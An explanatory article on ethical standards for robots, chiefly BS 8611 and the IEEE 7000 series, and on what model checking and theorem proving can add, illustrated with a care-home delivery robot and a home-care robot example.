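# Ethical standards for robots and autonomous systems, and what formal verification of moral reasoning can add to them

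## What ethical standards and formal verification are

An ethical standard for robots is a document that a recognised body publishes after its members agree on it, and that sets requirements or guidance for designing and using robots without harming or wronging people. Such standards are voluntary unless a law makes them binding. Formal verification is a branch of software engineering in which engineers state precisely what a system must or must not do and prove mathematically that the system, or a model of it, complies. Researchers in formal verification write in logic and settle disputes by proof, whereas standards committees use ordinary language, discussion and votes. Both groups are interested in autonomous systems because the software in these systems makes decisions without human control, and somebody has to check those decisions as well as the hardware.

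Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot carries medicines and parcels from a storeroom to residents' rooms in a care home. Its makers want it to follow one rule: never enter an occupied room without permission. This is a modest ethical rule. Nobody gets hurt if the robot breaks it, but a resident who is dressing or asleep could fairly complain.

### Who writes standards

Under the international definition, as given by the Croatian standards body HZN, a standard is a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Many of the recognised bodies are national. The United Kingdom's is the British Standards Institution (BSI), which says it manages "voluntary consensus standards" under a memorandum with the government (BSI, 2016). Its committees typically include industry bodies, testing organisations,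 government, consumers and users of standards, according to BSI's *What is a standard?* The public has at least two months to comment on a draft before the committee revises it and approves a final text.

National bodies make up the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC (2026), the first common set of procedures for both, describes how a proposal becomes a standard. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the participating countries that vote, and at least four or five of them must promise to provide experts. A working group, whose members ISO treats as independent experts rather than national delegates, then writes the draft. The committee's member countries comment on it until the chair judges that they have reached consensus. Every national body then has 12 weeks to vote. The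 draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

Consensus here means general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders must hear sustained objections and try in good faith to resolve them, but they do not need unanimity. A country that votes against a draft at the 12-week stage must add comments "of a technical nature", or its vote does not count. It is unclear how a purely moral objection would be treated, but presumably the country has to tie it to particular clauses and propose other wording.

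The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, works through individuals and companies instead of countries. Under IEEE (2024), any interested person who meets the procedural requirements may state a position and have the working group consider it, and people with a direct stake can appeal. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) sets out the voting rules in its *Standards Board Operations Manual*. No single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the voting group. Three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and three-quarters of those who vote yes or no must approve. Anyone may comment during a 60-day public review, but people outside the group must buy the draft to read it. There is also a fee to vote.

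Approval under rules like these means that the people who took part were willing to accept the text. That is nearly all anyone needs from a standard for the dimensions of a plug. When a standard answers a moral question, approval gives the answer some legitimacy but doesn't make it right, and the legitimacy depends on who took part. IEEE SA forbids dominance by one interest but calls the presence of affected parties only "desirable", so a standard on care robots could pass without any care-home residents voting on it.

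### Guides, process standards, product requirements and laws

Documents from these bodies differ a good deal in how much they demand. IEEE SA separates standards, which contain mandatory requirements and use the verb "shall", from recommended practices, which use "should", and from guides, which suggest alternative approaches without a clear-cut recommendation. ISO likewise publishes guides that contain no requirements, and its standards proper include product standards, test methods, codes of practice and standards for how an organisation manages itself. The care-home robot could come under any of the following:

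- A guide might name bedroom privacy as something designers should think about, and describe several ways to protect it. A manufacturer can follow such a guide well or badly but can hardly fail it.
- A process standard might require the manufacturer to interview residents, record their objections and show how each one affected the design. An auditor can check the records. The robot could still barge into bedrooms.
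- A product requirement would concern the robot itself: it shall not enter an occupied room without permission. A laboratory can test for that.
- A law could forbid care homes to use robots that break the rule, and set a penalty.

A mandatory requirement in a standard, marked by "shall", binds only those who claim to conform to the standard, unless a law or contract requires conformity. ISO's *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) explains that governments set public policy and that standards sometimes support it. For example, legislators can write a short law that refers to a standard for the technical detail.

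Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets stated requirements. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, compare certifying machines with licensing people. A certificate for a tool confirms that the manufacturer has taken the necessary steps to avoid or reduce foreseeable risks within set limits of use. A surgeon or a driver has to pass an examination, because they must use judgement in situations that nobody can list in advance. An autonomous robot falls between the two, because it is a manufactured product that also makes decisions. The value of a certificate also depends on the standard used. An auditor who applies a process standard certifies how the company works, and may never have seen the robot operate.

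### Ethics for builders and ethics for machines

Most ethical standards for robots set out what designers, manufacturers and operators owe to the people a robot affects. They cover questions such as whether to put a camera in a bedroom, whether to let a child believe that a toy is fond of them, and who is responsible for an accident. A robot can meet these standards even if nothing in its software deals with ethics.

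Machine ethics is the study of machines that take ethical considerations into account in their own decisions. The term "robot ethics" is ambiguous, but the philosopher James Moor (2007) uses it to mean machine ethics in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, where he distinguishes four kinds of agent. An ethical-impact agent only needs to have effects that are good or bad for people, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are the cash machine that must pay out the right amount and the cockpit device that warns of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a range of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality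 and free will, as adult humans do. Machine ethics can make considerable progress without settling whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent.

The contrast between implicit and explicit agents matters most for verification. Suppose the delivery robot has a fixed instruction to stop at the door whenever its sensor reads "occupied". It is an implicit ethical agent, because it acts in accordance with a principle of privacy that its designers had in mind but did not put in the software. If the software instead contains a principle about privacy and another about urgent medicine, with a method for ranking them when a resident needs insulin and does not answer, the robot is at least a simple explicit agent. Moor concedes that the difference may be one of degree, and a robot with two rules and a fixed ranking is near the border. An engineer can verify the fixed instruction by checking the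 robot's behaviour at the door, but ranked principles also require checking that the reasoning always picks the action that the ranking favours.

Moor proposed to judge explicit agents by experience rather than by proof, comparing their decisions with human judgements and examining the justifications they offer, much as people come to trust a colleague. He also cautioned that competence does not settle whether a robot should be the one to decide, a point that applies to any method of judging competence. For example, a woman may prefer to choose her next meal herself even if a robot is able to choose it for her.

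### Proving that a robot keeps a rule

A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the delivery robot it could read

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{enter} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{occupied} \lor \mathit{permission})\big)$$

where **G** means "at every moment of every possible run". In words: whenever the robot enters a room, either the room is not occupied or the robot has permission.

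A proof also needs something to be about. Engineers usually build a model, a simplified description that keeps only what matters to the rule. Four states are enough here:

- Corridor: the robot is travelling. At a door it switches to Waiting if the sensor reads "occupied" and to Cleared if the sensor reads "empty".
- Waiting: the robot stands at the door of a room that reads "occupied", without permission. It switches to Cleared if the occupant says yes or the reading changes to "empty", and returns to Corridor if it gets a refusal or no answer.
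- Cleared: the robot stands at the door and either the sensor reads "empty" or the occupant has agreed. It switches to Inside, or back to Waiting if somebody walks into the empty room first.
- Inside: the robot drops off the parcel and returns to Corridor, and the program deletes any permission.

Model checking automatically verifies a system or model by exploring every state it can reach. This model has only seven possible moves, so it can be checked by hand. The only entry is the move from Cleared to Inside, and the robot can be in Cleared only with an "empty" reading or with permission, so the rule holds in every run. Suppose a programmer adds a timeout that sends the robot in after five minutes in Waiting. The model checker would find the path Corridor, Waiting, Inside and print it as a counterexample. Testing would miss this path unless a test kept the robot waiting for five minutes.

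The weakness of the method is that the number of states grows rapidly with the size of the system. If the home had 20 rooms, the robot could be in the corridor, at any of 20 doors or inside any of 20 rooms, which makes 41 positions. Each room is occupied or not, and permission for each is present or absent. This gives 41 × 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 45 trillion, although many can never arise. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, names this state-space explosion as one of the two main drawbacks of model checking, along with the work of writing the specifications.

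Theorem proving avoids the enumeration. The engineer derives the conclusion from axioms by rules of logic, and a computer checks the steps. For the delivery robot, the proof is by induction. Before its first move, the robot has broken no rule. Suppose it has kept the rule for its first *n* moves. Its next move is either not an entry, which cannot break the rule, or an entry from Cleared, which the rule allows. So it keeps the rule for *n* + 1 moves, and therefore for any number of moves, in a building with any number of rooms. Real cases are harder. Luckcuck describes a proof that a ground rover keeps its distance from fixed and moving obstacles, in which the software found 85% of the steps and people supplied the rest. The results can also be hard to explain to people without a mathematical background, which matters if the audience is a standards committee.

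Both methods work best on software whose reasons for acting are explicit. A common design is the BDI agent, a program that chooses actions from stored beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions. The delivery robot's "beliefs" are data entries such as "room 12 is occupied". Some model checkers run directly on the code of such agents, so there is no separate model that might differ from the program. Luckcuck recommends leaving a robot's high-level decisions to such programs and using learned components, such as image classifiers, only where a wrong output cannot directly move the machine.

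### A faulty sensor and a faulty rule

The care home's occupancy sensor detects motion, so it reads "empty" when a resident is asleep. The robot goes from Corridor to Cleared to Inside and wakes her. The model permits every one of these moves, and the proof is correct. But "occupied" in the formula stood for the sensor's reading, so the engineers had proved only that the robot never enters a room without permission when the sensor reads "occupied". Luckcuck notes that checks on a robot's decisions "assume the correctness of the system's sensors". He calls the general problem the reality gap, the difference between the models engineers build at design time and the world the robot ends up in.

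Engineers can put the fault into the model by using one variable for whether the room is occupied and another for the sensor reading, and letting the two disagree. The model checker then finds a violation in two moves, and fixing it involves an ethical choice. A robot that knocks at every door can either treat silence as a refusal, in which case it can never deliver to an empty room, or take it as a sign that nobody is there, in which case it will walk in on anyone asleep inside.

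Some model checkers also handle probabilities. For example, if the robot visits 20 occupied rooms a day and the sensor misses one occupant in a hundred, the robot will walk in on someone about once every five days, and it is up to the residents to decide whether that is tolerable.

Luckcuck also suggests a monitor that compares the running robot with its specification. The monitor helps only if it has independent information, such as a reading from a pressure pad in the bed, because the same motion sensor would give it the same false reading. Models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a case in which a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test.

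Even a robot with a perfect sensor can fail a resident if its rule is wrong. If she has collapsed and cannot answer the door, the robot carrying her medicine waits and then leaves, as the rule requires. The model matches the world, but the rule is at fault. Some residents may also not want a robot in their bedroom while they are out, and the rule does not protect them. Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. In Barry Boehm's phrasing, which Luckcuck repeats, the question in verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question in validation is "Am I building the right product?" Validation means finding out whether the specification and the finished robot are what people need, and a proof cannot replace talking to them.

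### What a proof could add to a standard

The value of formal verification to the people who write and apply ethical standards depends on whether anyone can make an ethical norm precise enough to check, and whether a proof that a machine follows the norm would be useful evidence to those people.

The care-home rule is far easier to make precise than "respect residents' dignity" would be, but it still leaves gaps. It doesn't specify whether a nod counts as permission, or whether a yes counts if it came from a resident with dementia or was given yesterday. Charisi and colleagues argue that programmers can implement general ethical guidelines only in a reduced form, restricted to one preferably clear interpretation, and that it is unsettled who should supply that interpretation. Standards bodies, designers and users all have a claim. Charisi and colleagues also don't assume that a norm has to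 become a logical rule. It could instead become a set of test scenarios, or statistical limits on behaviour across many cases. Moor is more hopeful, writing in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that programming abstract ideas "can do much to refine them". A committee that has to decide whether a nod counts learns something about its own rule, even if nobody ever proves anything. This fits with the survey of industry projects that Luckcuck cites, in which engineers used formal methods most often simply to write requirements down.

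Charisi and colleagues think full formal verification of a complete, complex robot is unlikely to be realistic, partly because some components are learned and partly because of the robot's size as a system. They consider proofs about core parts feasible and say these "can provide some evidence". They would let the regulator, manufacturer or user decide how much evidence is enough, provided that the extent of the checking is clear. That condition is important because a claim such as "proved never to enter an occupied room without permission" could be used in advertising, and they warn that early marketing can lead customers to trust a machine more than it deserves. A certifier would need to know what "occupied" meant in the proof, how often the sensor fails, and who chose the rule.

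The certifier would also need a standard to certify against. In 2017 Charisi and colleagues wrote that regulators would have to determine whether a machine's ethics comply with the appropriate standards, and added in a footnote that those standards did not yet exist.

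## BS 8611, the British guide to ethical hazards in robots

BS 8611 is a British standard, published by BSI in April 2016, that helps designers find and reduce the ways a robot could harm people's well-being, including ways that involve no injury. It is mostly about what people should do when they design and operate robots, with little on how a robot should reason, so it does not fill the gap that Charisi and colleagues noted in 2017, the lack of standards for a machine's ethics. It is also only a guide. Its foreword rules out claims of compliance, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account in the trade press. Manufacturers therefore can't advertise a robot as complying with BS 8611, and auditors can't certify that it does.

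### From five principles to a second edition

The guide's principles go back to September 2010, when two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held a meeting of people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science. The group wrote five rules, which went online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published formally. In shortened form:

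1. Nobody should design a robot whose sole or main purpose is to kill or injure people, unless national security requires it.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
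5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group found the fourth rule the hardest to word. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots* that the rule remains ambiguous because it doesn't specify what counts as deceptive or who decides whether a user is vulnerable. They want designers to treat every user as vulnerable.

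Winfield (2011), a roboticist in the group, presented the rules as an update of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but described them as "not laws for robots, but guiding principles for roboticists". Asimov's fictional laws require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues object that a robot cannot know every way a human might come to harm, and that Asimov's stories are full of loopholes. Their main objection is that any law should apply to the people who design and use robots, not to the robots themselves.

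When BS 8611 came out, journalists compared it to Asimov's laws of robotics, mostly without qualification. The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* (2016) introduced it as "a more official version" of Asimov's rules, and Digital Trends reported that the guidelines "start by echoing" them. The sentence Digital Trends quoted is the EPSRC's first rule, without its exception for national security, and it restricts what people may design. A kitchen robot that accidentally scalds someone breaks Asimov's first law, but its designers have not broken the rule in BS 8611, because they didn't build it to scald people. Winfield said in ProcessOnline's *Official standard for robot ethics released* that the document "basically sets out how to do an ethical risk assessment of a robot".

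Winfield joined the BSI working group in 2011. In *RoboTED*, Winfield (2020) explains that research ethics committees have long assessed ethical risks, and that the new idea was to add such risks to safety engineers' existing assessments. BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* lists engineers, manufacturers, safety experts, ethicists and philosophers among the drafters, but does not mention users. The text also became softer before publication. The title of the clause on system design changed from "requirements" in BSI's earlier draft, *15/30320088 DC*, to "recommendations" in the published edition.

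BSI later revised the guide because new types of robots had brought new ethical issues. The second edition replaced the first on 27 March 2023. It updates the main table of hazards, the clause of ethical guidelines and the clause on verification and validation so that users can "better identify ethical risks" (BSI, 2023). The scope now refers to a robot's whole lifecycle, but the basic definitions stayed the same. In the proposal for the revision, BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the committee warned that the suggested mitigations may not be enough in every scenario.

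### Ethical harm, hazard and risk

In BS 8611, ethical harm means anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. The guide's examples include stress, embarrassment, anxiety, addiction, deception and humiliation. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability that the harm occurs, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard. When the care-home delivery robot enters a bedroom unannounced, for instance, the hazard is the unannounced entry and the harm is the resident's embarrassment. The risk depends on how often the robot enters and what it interrupts.

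BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) counts physical hazards as ethical hazards because most of them bring "psychological hazards due to fear and stress". A patient may fear a robot arm that could strike them, so a guard that stops the arm protects the patient's peace of mind as well as their body. The guide therefore treats safety features as part of ethical design, although it leaves the technical safety requirements to existing safety standards. A robot can meet all of those standards and still frighten people, so the guide asks designers to make a separate assessment of perceived harm, such as the shock of a near miss with a vehicle that was always going to stop.

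### How an assessment works

The assessment starts from a four-page table. Each row names a hazard and the risk it creates, then suggests a mitigation and a way to check it. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, count 20 hazards in the 2016 edition, in four groups:

- Societal hazards include loss of trust, deception, invasion of privacy, addiction to robots and loss of employment.
- Application hazards arise from how people use the robot. They include misuse, dehumanisation and self-learning systems that exceed their remit.
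- Commercial and financial hazards include unequal access, lack of informed consent and confusion over legal responsibility.
- Environmental hazards come from the robot itself and from its operation.

Designers go through the hazards with the people, and where relevant the animals, that the robot is likely to affect. They then estimate each risk, in words or numbers, for normal use, foreseeable misuse, unauthorised use and control system failures. As a general principle, the ethical risk should be no higher than if a human operator performed the same action. Robots that learn need extra attention because identical machines can come to behave differently, so operators need a way to tell which ones have changed.

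The order of remedies comes from machine safety. Designers first try to remove the hazard through "inherently ethical design". If that is impracticable, they add safeguards and aim to make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. They then check that the measures work and tell users about the ethical risks that remain. Designers also have to make sure that no new risks arise because some users cannot read a manual or hear an alarm.

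### Over-reliance on a home-care robot

Suppose a company is developing a robot for an 80-year-old woman who lives alone. It fetches things for her and phones her daughter if it detects a fall. When BSI announced the guide, its head of manufacturing named over-dependence on robots as one of the hazards that developers need to address.

The company interviews the woman, her daughter and a visiting carer, and finds two kinds of over-reliance. The woman may stop walking to the kitchen and lose strength. The daughter may stop phoning every day because she assumes the robot will alert her.

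Say the robot fetches 15 things a day, whereas the carer visits twice a day. A carer who fetched everything would do the same kind of harm but much less of it, so the robot fails the comparison with a human. On the second risk, suppose the woman falls twice a year and the robot misses one fall in 20. It will then miss about one fall every ten years. That is better than a carer who is usually somewhere else. But the daily call meant that somebody would find out within a day, and without it the woman could lie on the floor for longer. The company might write:

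| Hazard | Risk | Mitigation | Verification or validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman relies on the robot to fetch things | She walks less and loses strength | If she can safely reach the item, the robot offers to walk there with her, and fetches it only if she declines | Software verification of the offer; a physiotherapist's assessment after three months |
| Her daughter relies on the fall alarm | Nobody comes after a missed fall | The daily call stays in the care plan, and the robot never sends an "all is well" message | Tests with staged falls; an interview about what the daughter thinks the robot can detect |

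The company would also tell both women that the alarm misses about one fall in 20, and have the robot repeat this aloud if the mother's eyesight is poor.

A robot that refused to fetch anything within the woman's reach would do more for her strength but would override her wishes. The 2016 edition upholds both well-being and dignity but gives no method for settling a conflict between its norms, so the company and the woman would have to work this out. Designers can also remove a function. Winfield and Winkle assessed RoboTed, a hypothetical robot teddy bear that lets parents watch and listen to their child remotely. They recommended removing this function because they saw a great danger that parents would come to rely on it. Removing the fall alarm would probably leave the woman worse off, so the company keeps it and adds a safeguard.

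### Whether a proof would count as evidence

The 2016 edition lists six methods of verification and validation. Designers can verify the software, run compliance tests, have users validate the robot, consult experts, assess the legal position, or assess the economic and social effects. The guide also mentions techniques for automatically verifying that a system precisely meets its specification, including "algorithmic" and "stochastic" ones. Model checking is an algorithmic technique, and "stochastic" presumably refers to its probabilistic form. A formal proof could therefore count as verification, although the guide does not call for one. One row of its table covers robots that place inappropriate trust in a human and so come under malign or inadequate control. The mitigation is a model of appropriate human control, and the suggested evidence is software verification together with expert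 guidance.

In the home-care example, a model checker could prove

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\mathit{fetch} \land \mathit{reachable}) \rightarrow \mathit{declined}\big)$$

which means that whenever the robot fetches something the woman could reach, she has already declined to walk. This would be good evidence that the mitigation is in the software. It would not show that she ever accepts the offer, or that whoever marked the top shelf as "reachable" was right. That is a job for the physiotherapist.

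BS 8611 acknowledges that a precise ethical specification may be difficult to obtain, and that validation may give different results with different users. It also calls for evaluators to examine why an autonomous system makes a decision, as well as what it does. This favours programs with explicit reasons, such as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, over learned components.

The guide also raises the option of an "ethical verification system", a component that works independently of the main controller and monitors the ethical outcomes of the robot's actions. A robot could have several, for example one for privacy and one for environmental effects, but then somebody has to decide what happens when they conflict. Such a system resembles the ethical layer that machine ethics researchers have built. A small, separate component is much easier to verify than a whole robot.

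### Who has used the guide

The most detailed account of BS 8611 in use comes from PfleKoRo, a German project to develop a robot that helps nurses reposition and hold bedridden patients. *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team first identified risks from the literature, focus groups with 16 nurses, and interviews with eight patients and relatives. The team then wrote requirements to reduce the risks and chose a method for checking each requirement.

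The results depended a good deal on whom the researchers asked. When the nurses named the most important issues, they mentioned safety ten times, the effort of using the robot eight times and privacy only once. Six of the eight patients and relatives worried about staffing, for example that managers would count the robot as a nurse. Nobody in either group mentioned that the robot might fail to recognise the position of a dark-skinned patient's leg, a risk the team derived from the literature.

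The team assigned hardware or software verification to requirements about the robot's functions and design, legal assessment to data protection and liability, and user validation to questions such as how patients experience being moved by a robot. Proof would therefore cover only part of the list. The team had not yet evaluated a prototype, so the study shows that the guide can shape a project's requirements but not that it leads to a better robot. Nielsen and colleagues found the guide useful because the ethical risks went into the same risk analysis that the engineers used for safety. They also found that it offered little advice on how to involve users, and that its focus on what to avoid made it less suited to imagining what a good robot would do.

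Other published applications also come from researchers. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, apply the 2023 edition to four fictional robot swarms and cite an earlier assessment of a hospital disinfection robot. Verification specialists also use the guide's terms. Luckcuck, for example, recommends that any hazard assessment include ethical hazards and that engineers design them out before the system goes into operation. Companies may well use the guide privately, but nobody can claim compliance with it, so there are no certificates to show how many do.

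### Objections to the guide

One complaint is that manufacturers can ignore the guide without penalty. Winfield argued in 2017 that standards need "teeth" and should underpin regulation, as they do in aviation. Defenders usually reply that a guide can cover hazards nobody yet knows how to test for, and that others can give it force. Winfield welcomed a European Parliament proposal that applications for robotics funding include a risk assessment, and noted that BS 8611 already offered guidance on how to do one. Organisations that want a standard they can conform to can use the IEEE's later process standard for ethical design. China is turning to mandatory rules on emotional dependence.

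The guide is also expensive for a short document. The first edition cost £158, or half that for BSI members. The German standards body DIN sells the 30-page second edition from €282.70, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), and the version that marks the changes is sold separately. A robot manufacturer can easily afford this, but the price would put off a daughter who wants to check whether the company should have considered over-reliance. The EPSRC principles are free, and open-access papers reproduce the guide's definitions and many of its hazards, but readers have to buy the guide to see the full table with its suggested mitigations and checks.

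The hardest objection to answer is that ethical risks are difficult to score. Winfield and Winkle concede that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust, that the process is subjective, and that the same robot may affect people from different cultures differently. Their own ratings also show that a score does little to determine the remedy. They rated two forms of over-trust in RoboTed as high: parents who rely on the remote child-minding function, and a child who can't tell whether her parents are listening. They proposed removing the function to address the first, and playing the parents' own voices whenever it is active to address the second. Removing the function would make the second remedy unnecessary.

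Winfield and Winkle advise design teams to consult users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds rather than rely on their own judgement. They also recommend bringing in psychologists or social scientists to help interpret the answers, and repeating the assessment as the product develops. Teams can measure some risks by tying them to something specific, such as how far the woman in the home-care example walks each day.

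## The IEEE standards on ethical design, transparency and shared vocabulary

The IEEE 7000 series of standards covers the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Unlike BS 8611, its main documents contain requirements that a manufacturer can claim to meet. IEEE 7000 prescribes a process for finding out what people value and building those values into a system, IEEE 7001 grades how transparent a system is, and IEEE 7007 defines words such as "norm" and "violation" in formal logic.

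### From Ethically Aligned Design to standards

The series grew out of the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which IEEE set up to bring together experts from many fields and countries. The Initiative's main document is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles and recommendations first published in 2016 and revised in 2019. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that more than 100 experts contributed to the first version. The document holds designers accountable for harmful output and recommends that both forensic analysts and the experts who designed a system evaluate it.

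Principles at this level are hard to audit, and a company can endorse a vague one without changing anything it makes. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, and complain that each set defines it vaguely and in its own way.

IEEE developed the standards alongside the principles. It authorised work on 7000 in June 2016, and projects for 7001 and 7007 followed within a year (IEEE, 2021). Its board approved all three standards between June and December 2021. They are free to download, so a care-home resident's family could read the standards a manufacturer says it has followed.

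### IEEE 7000: from a resident's remark to a requirement

The drafters of IEEE 7000 answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots, according to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*. The standard's four main processes are exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, identifying ethical requirements, and designing against the risks to those requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) give the fullest short explanation in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Both belonged to the working group, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair.

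A specialist called a Value Lead, who should know both ethics and engineering, guides the design team and a broad group of stakeholders through three questions. The utilitarian question is which values would gain or lose if many people used the system. The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect people's character in the long run. The duty ethics question is which values the team members consider so important that they want society to keep them. Where the local culture has a different ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question drawn from it.

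The Value Lead should keep ready-made lists of values out of this stage because such lists can influence the answers. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate this with students who analysed a location-tracking system for a fashion shop with elderly customers. One group had read a list of principles and named privacy as the most important issue. Another group had visited the shop instead, and learned that customers cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. Either the list or the visit could explain why the groups reached different answers.

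Suppose the makers of the care-home delivery robot follow the standard. One resident tells them she doesn't want anyone to walk in while she is dressing. Another doesn't want his neighbours to know what medicines he takes. The team groups both remarks under the core value of privacy, as "value qualities", meaning the particular forms that privacy takes here. It then searches the law and the philosophical literature for qualities that nobody mentioned, such as limits on how long the robot keeps camera images. One line of the team's records might run:

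| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | 1. Privacy |
| Value quality | 1.1 Control over who enters one's room |
| Ethical value requirement | 1.1.1 A resident can easily refuse the robot entry, where "easily" means that 19 in 20 residents manage it within ten seconds |
| Threat | The motion sensor misses a sleeping resident, so the robot never asks |
| Control | The robot enters without permission only if the motion sensor and a pressure pad in the bed both read "empty" |

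The ethical value requirement links what people care about to what engineers build. The team should word it concretely, with testable thresholds if possible. Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the machine, such as the home having enough staff to deliver medicines by hand to residents who turn the robot away. For each technical requirement, the team asks how it could fail and designs a control against each threat. If critical values such as health are at stake, Spiekermann and Winkler also want the team to estimate how likely and how damaging each threat is, and to record the risk that remains.

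All of this goes into a numbered Value Register, so an engineer who wonders why the robot needs a pressure pad can trace it back to the resident's remark. The last entry is also precise enough for a proof:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{enter} \rightarrow ((\mathit{motion\ empty} \land \mathit{pad\ empty}) \lor \mathit{permission})\big)$$

A model checker can confirm the last link in the chain, that the robot's program satisfies this formula, but not the earlier ones, such as whether "control over who enters" captures what the resident meant.

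### Whether a good process makes a good robot

An auditor with the register can check that the team consulted residents, that each important value led to a requirement, and that the robot passes the team's own tests. The auditor will find it much harder to object that the team chose the wrong values or set the pass mark too low. One resident in 20 may be unable to refuse the robot, and that could well be the resident who can't speak.

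Ranking the values raises the same problem. When a project produces ten or so core values, executives and stakeholder representatives rank them. They have to consider, among other criteria, whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider existing ethical guidelines, and may rank a value higher because of legal obligations. In the shop, customers might put helpfulness first, but privacy would still rank high because of data protection law.

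Within those limits, companies can reach different answers. Suppose a second manufacturer finds that residents' relatives care most about medicine arriving on time. It ranks punctuality above privacy, so its robot knocks twice and goes in. Both manufacturers could have complete registers and conform to IEEE 7000, although their robots treat a sleeping resident differently. Conformity therefore shows that the manufacturers followed a procedure, but the robots' behaviour needs separate evidence.

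There are two decent replies to this objection. A general standard can't list the right behaviour for every shop, hospital and care home, so a process may be the most it can require. The register also makes the manufacturer's choices visible, so a regulator or a relative who reads that the manufacturer put punctuality before privacy can object to that specific choice.

Some evidence suggests that the process finds problems engineers would otherwise miss. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways in which the platform could violate values and 63 values that it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams detect ten times as many potential harms as with ordinary methods. However, these figures count potential effects rather than observed ones, and the people who developed the method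 also reported the results. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would use it again. The method probably does change designs, but these results don't show that users are better off.

The analysis can also start too late. The telemedicine company had already fixed its business purpose when the analysis began, and its managers were reluctant to change it. Suppliers can be another obstacle, because the standard calls for partners who give access to their systems. A robot manufacturer that rents speech recognition from a cloud company may not get that access.

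### IEEE 7001: grading a robot's transparency

IEEE 7001 is about transparency. The 2020 draft that Winfield and colleagues describe defines this as the transfer of honest information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. An engineer who repairs a robot needs different information from a patient who lives with it, so the draft has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

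Each scale runs from 0 to 5. In abbreviated form, the levels for users and accident investigators of robots are:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
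| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer users a simulation without a manual. The log kept for investigators works like an aircraft's flight recorder, and some roboticists call such a device an ethical black box. For the public, level 1 requires the robot to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings about the data it collects. Lawyers get evidence of certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, ethical governance at level 3 and full audit trails at level 4. The level 2 requirement gives BS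 8611 some indirect force, because an auditor can check that a manufacturer has carried out the risk assessment that BS 8611 describes.

For certifiers, the lower levels consist of documents that describe the system and how its makers verified and validated it. A simulation comes at level 3, and above that certifiers may need the source code and everything else required to repeat the checks. If the system was formally verified, a certifier who has the model and the code can run the model checker again instead of trusting the manufacturer's report of the proof.

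Winfield and colleagues tried the draft on RoboTED, the fictional teddy bear that Winfield and Winkle had earlier assessed for ethical risks. They assumed that the manufacturer had added a data logger, as that assessment had recommended.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual that warns parents about addiction, deception and over-trust; an interactive online guide for parents and children |
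| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
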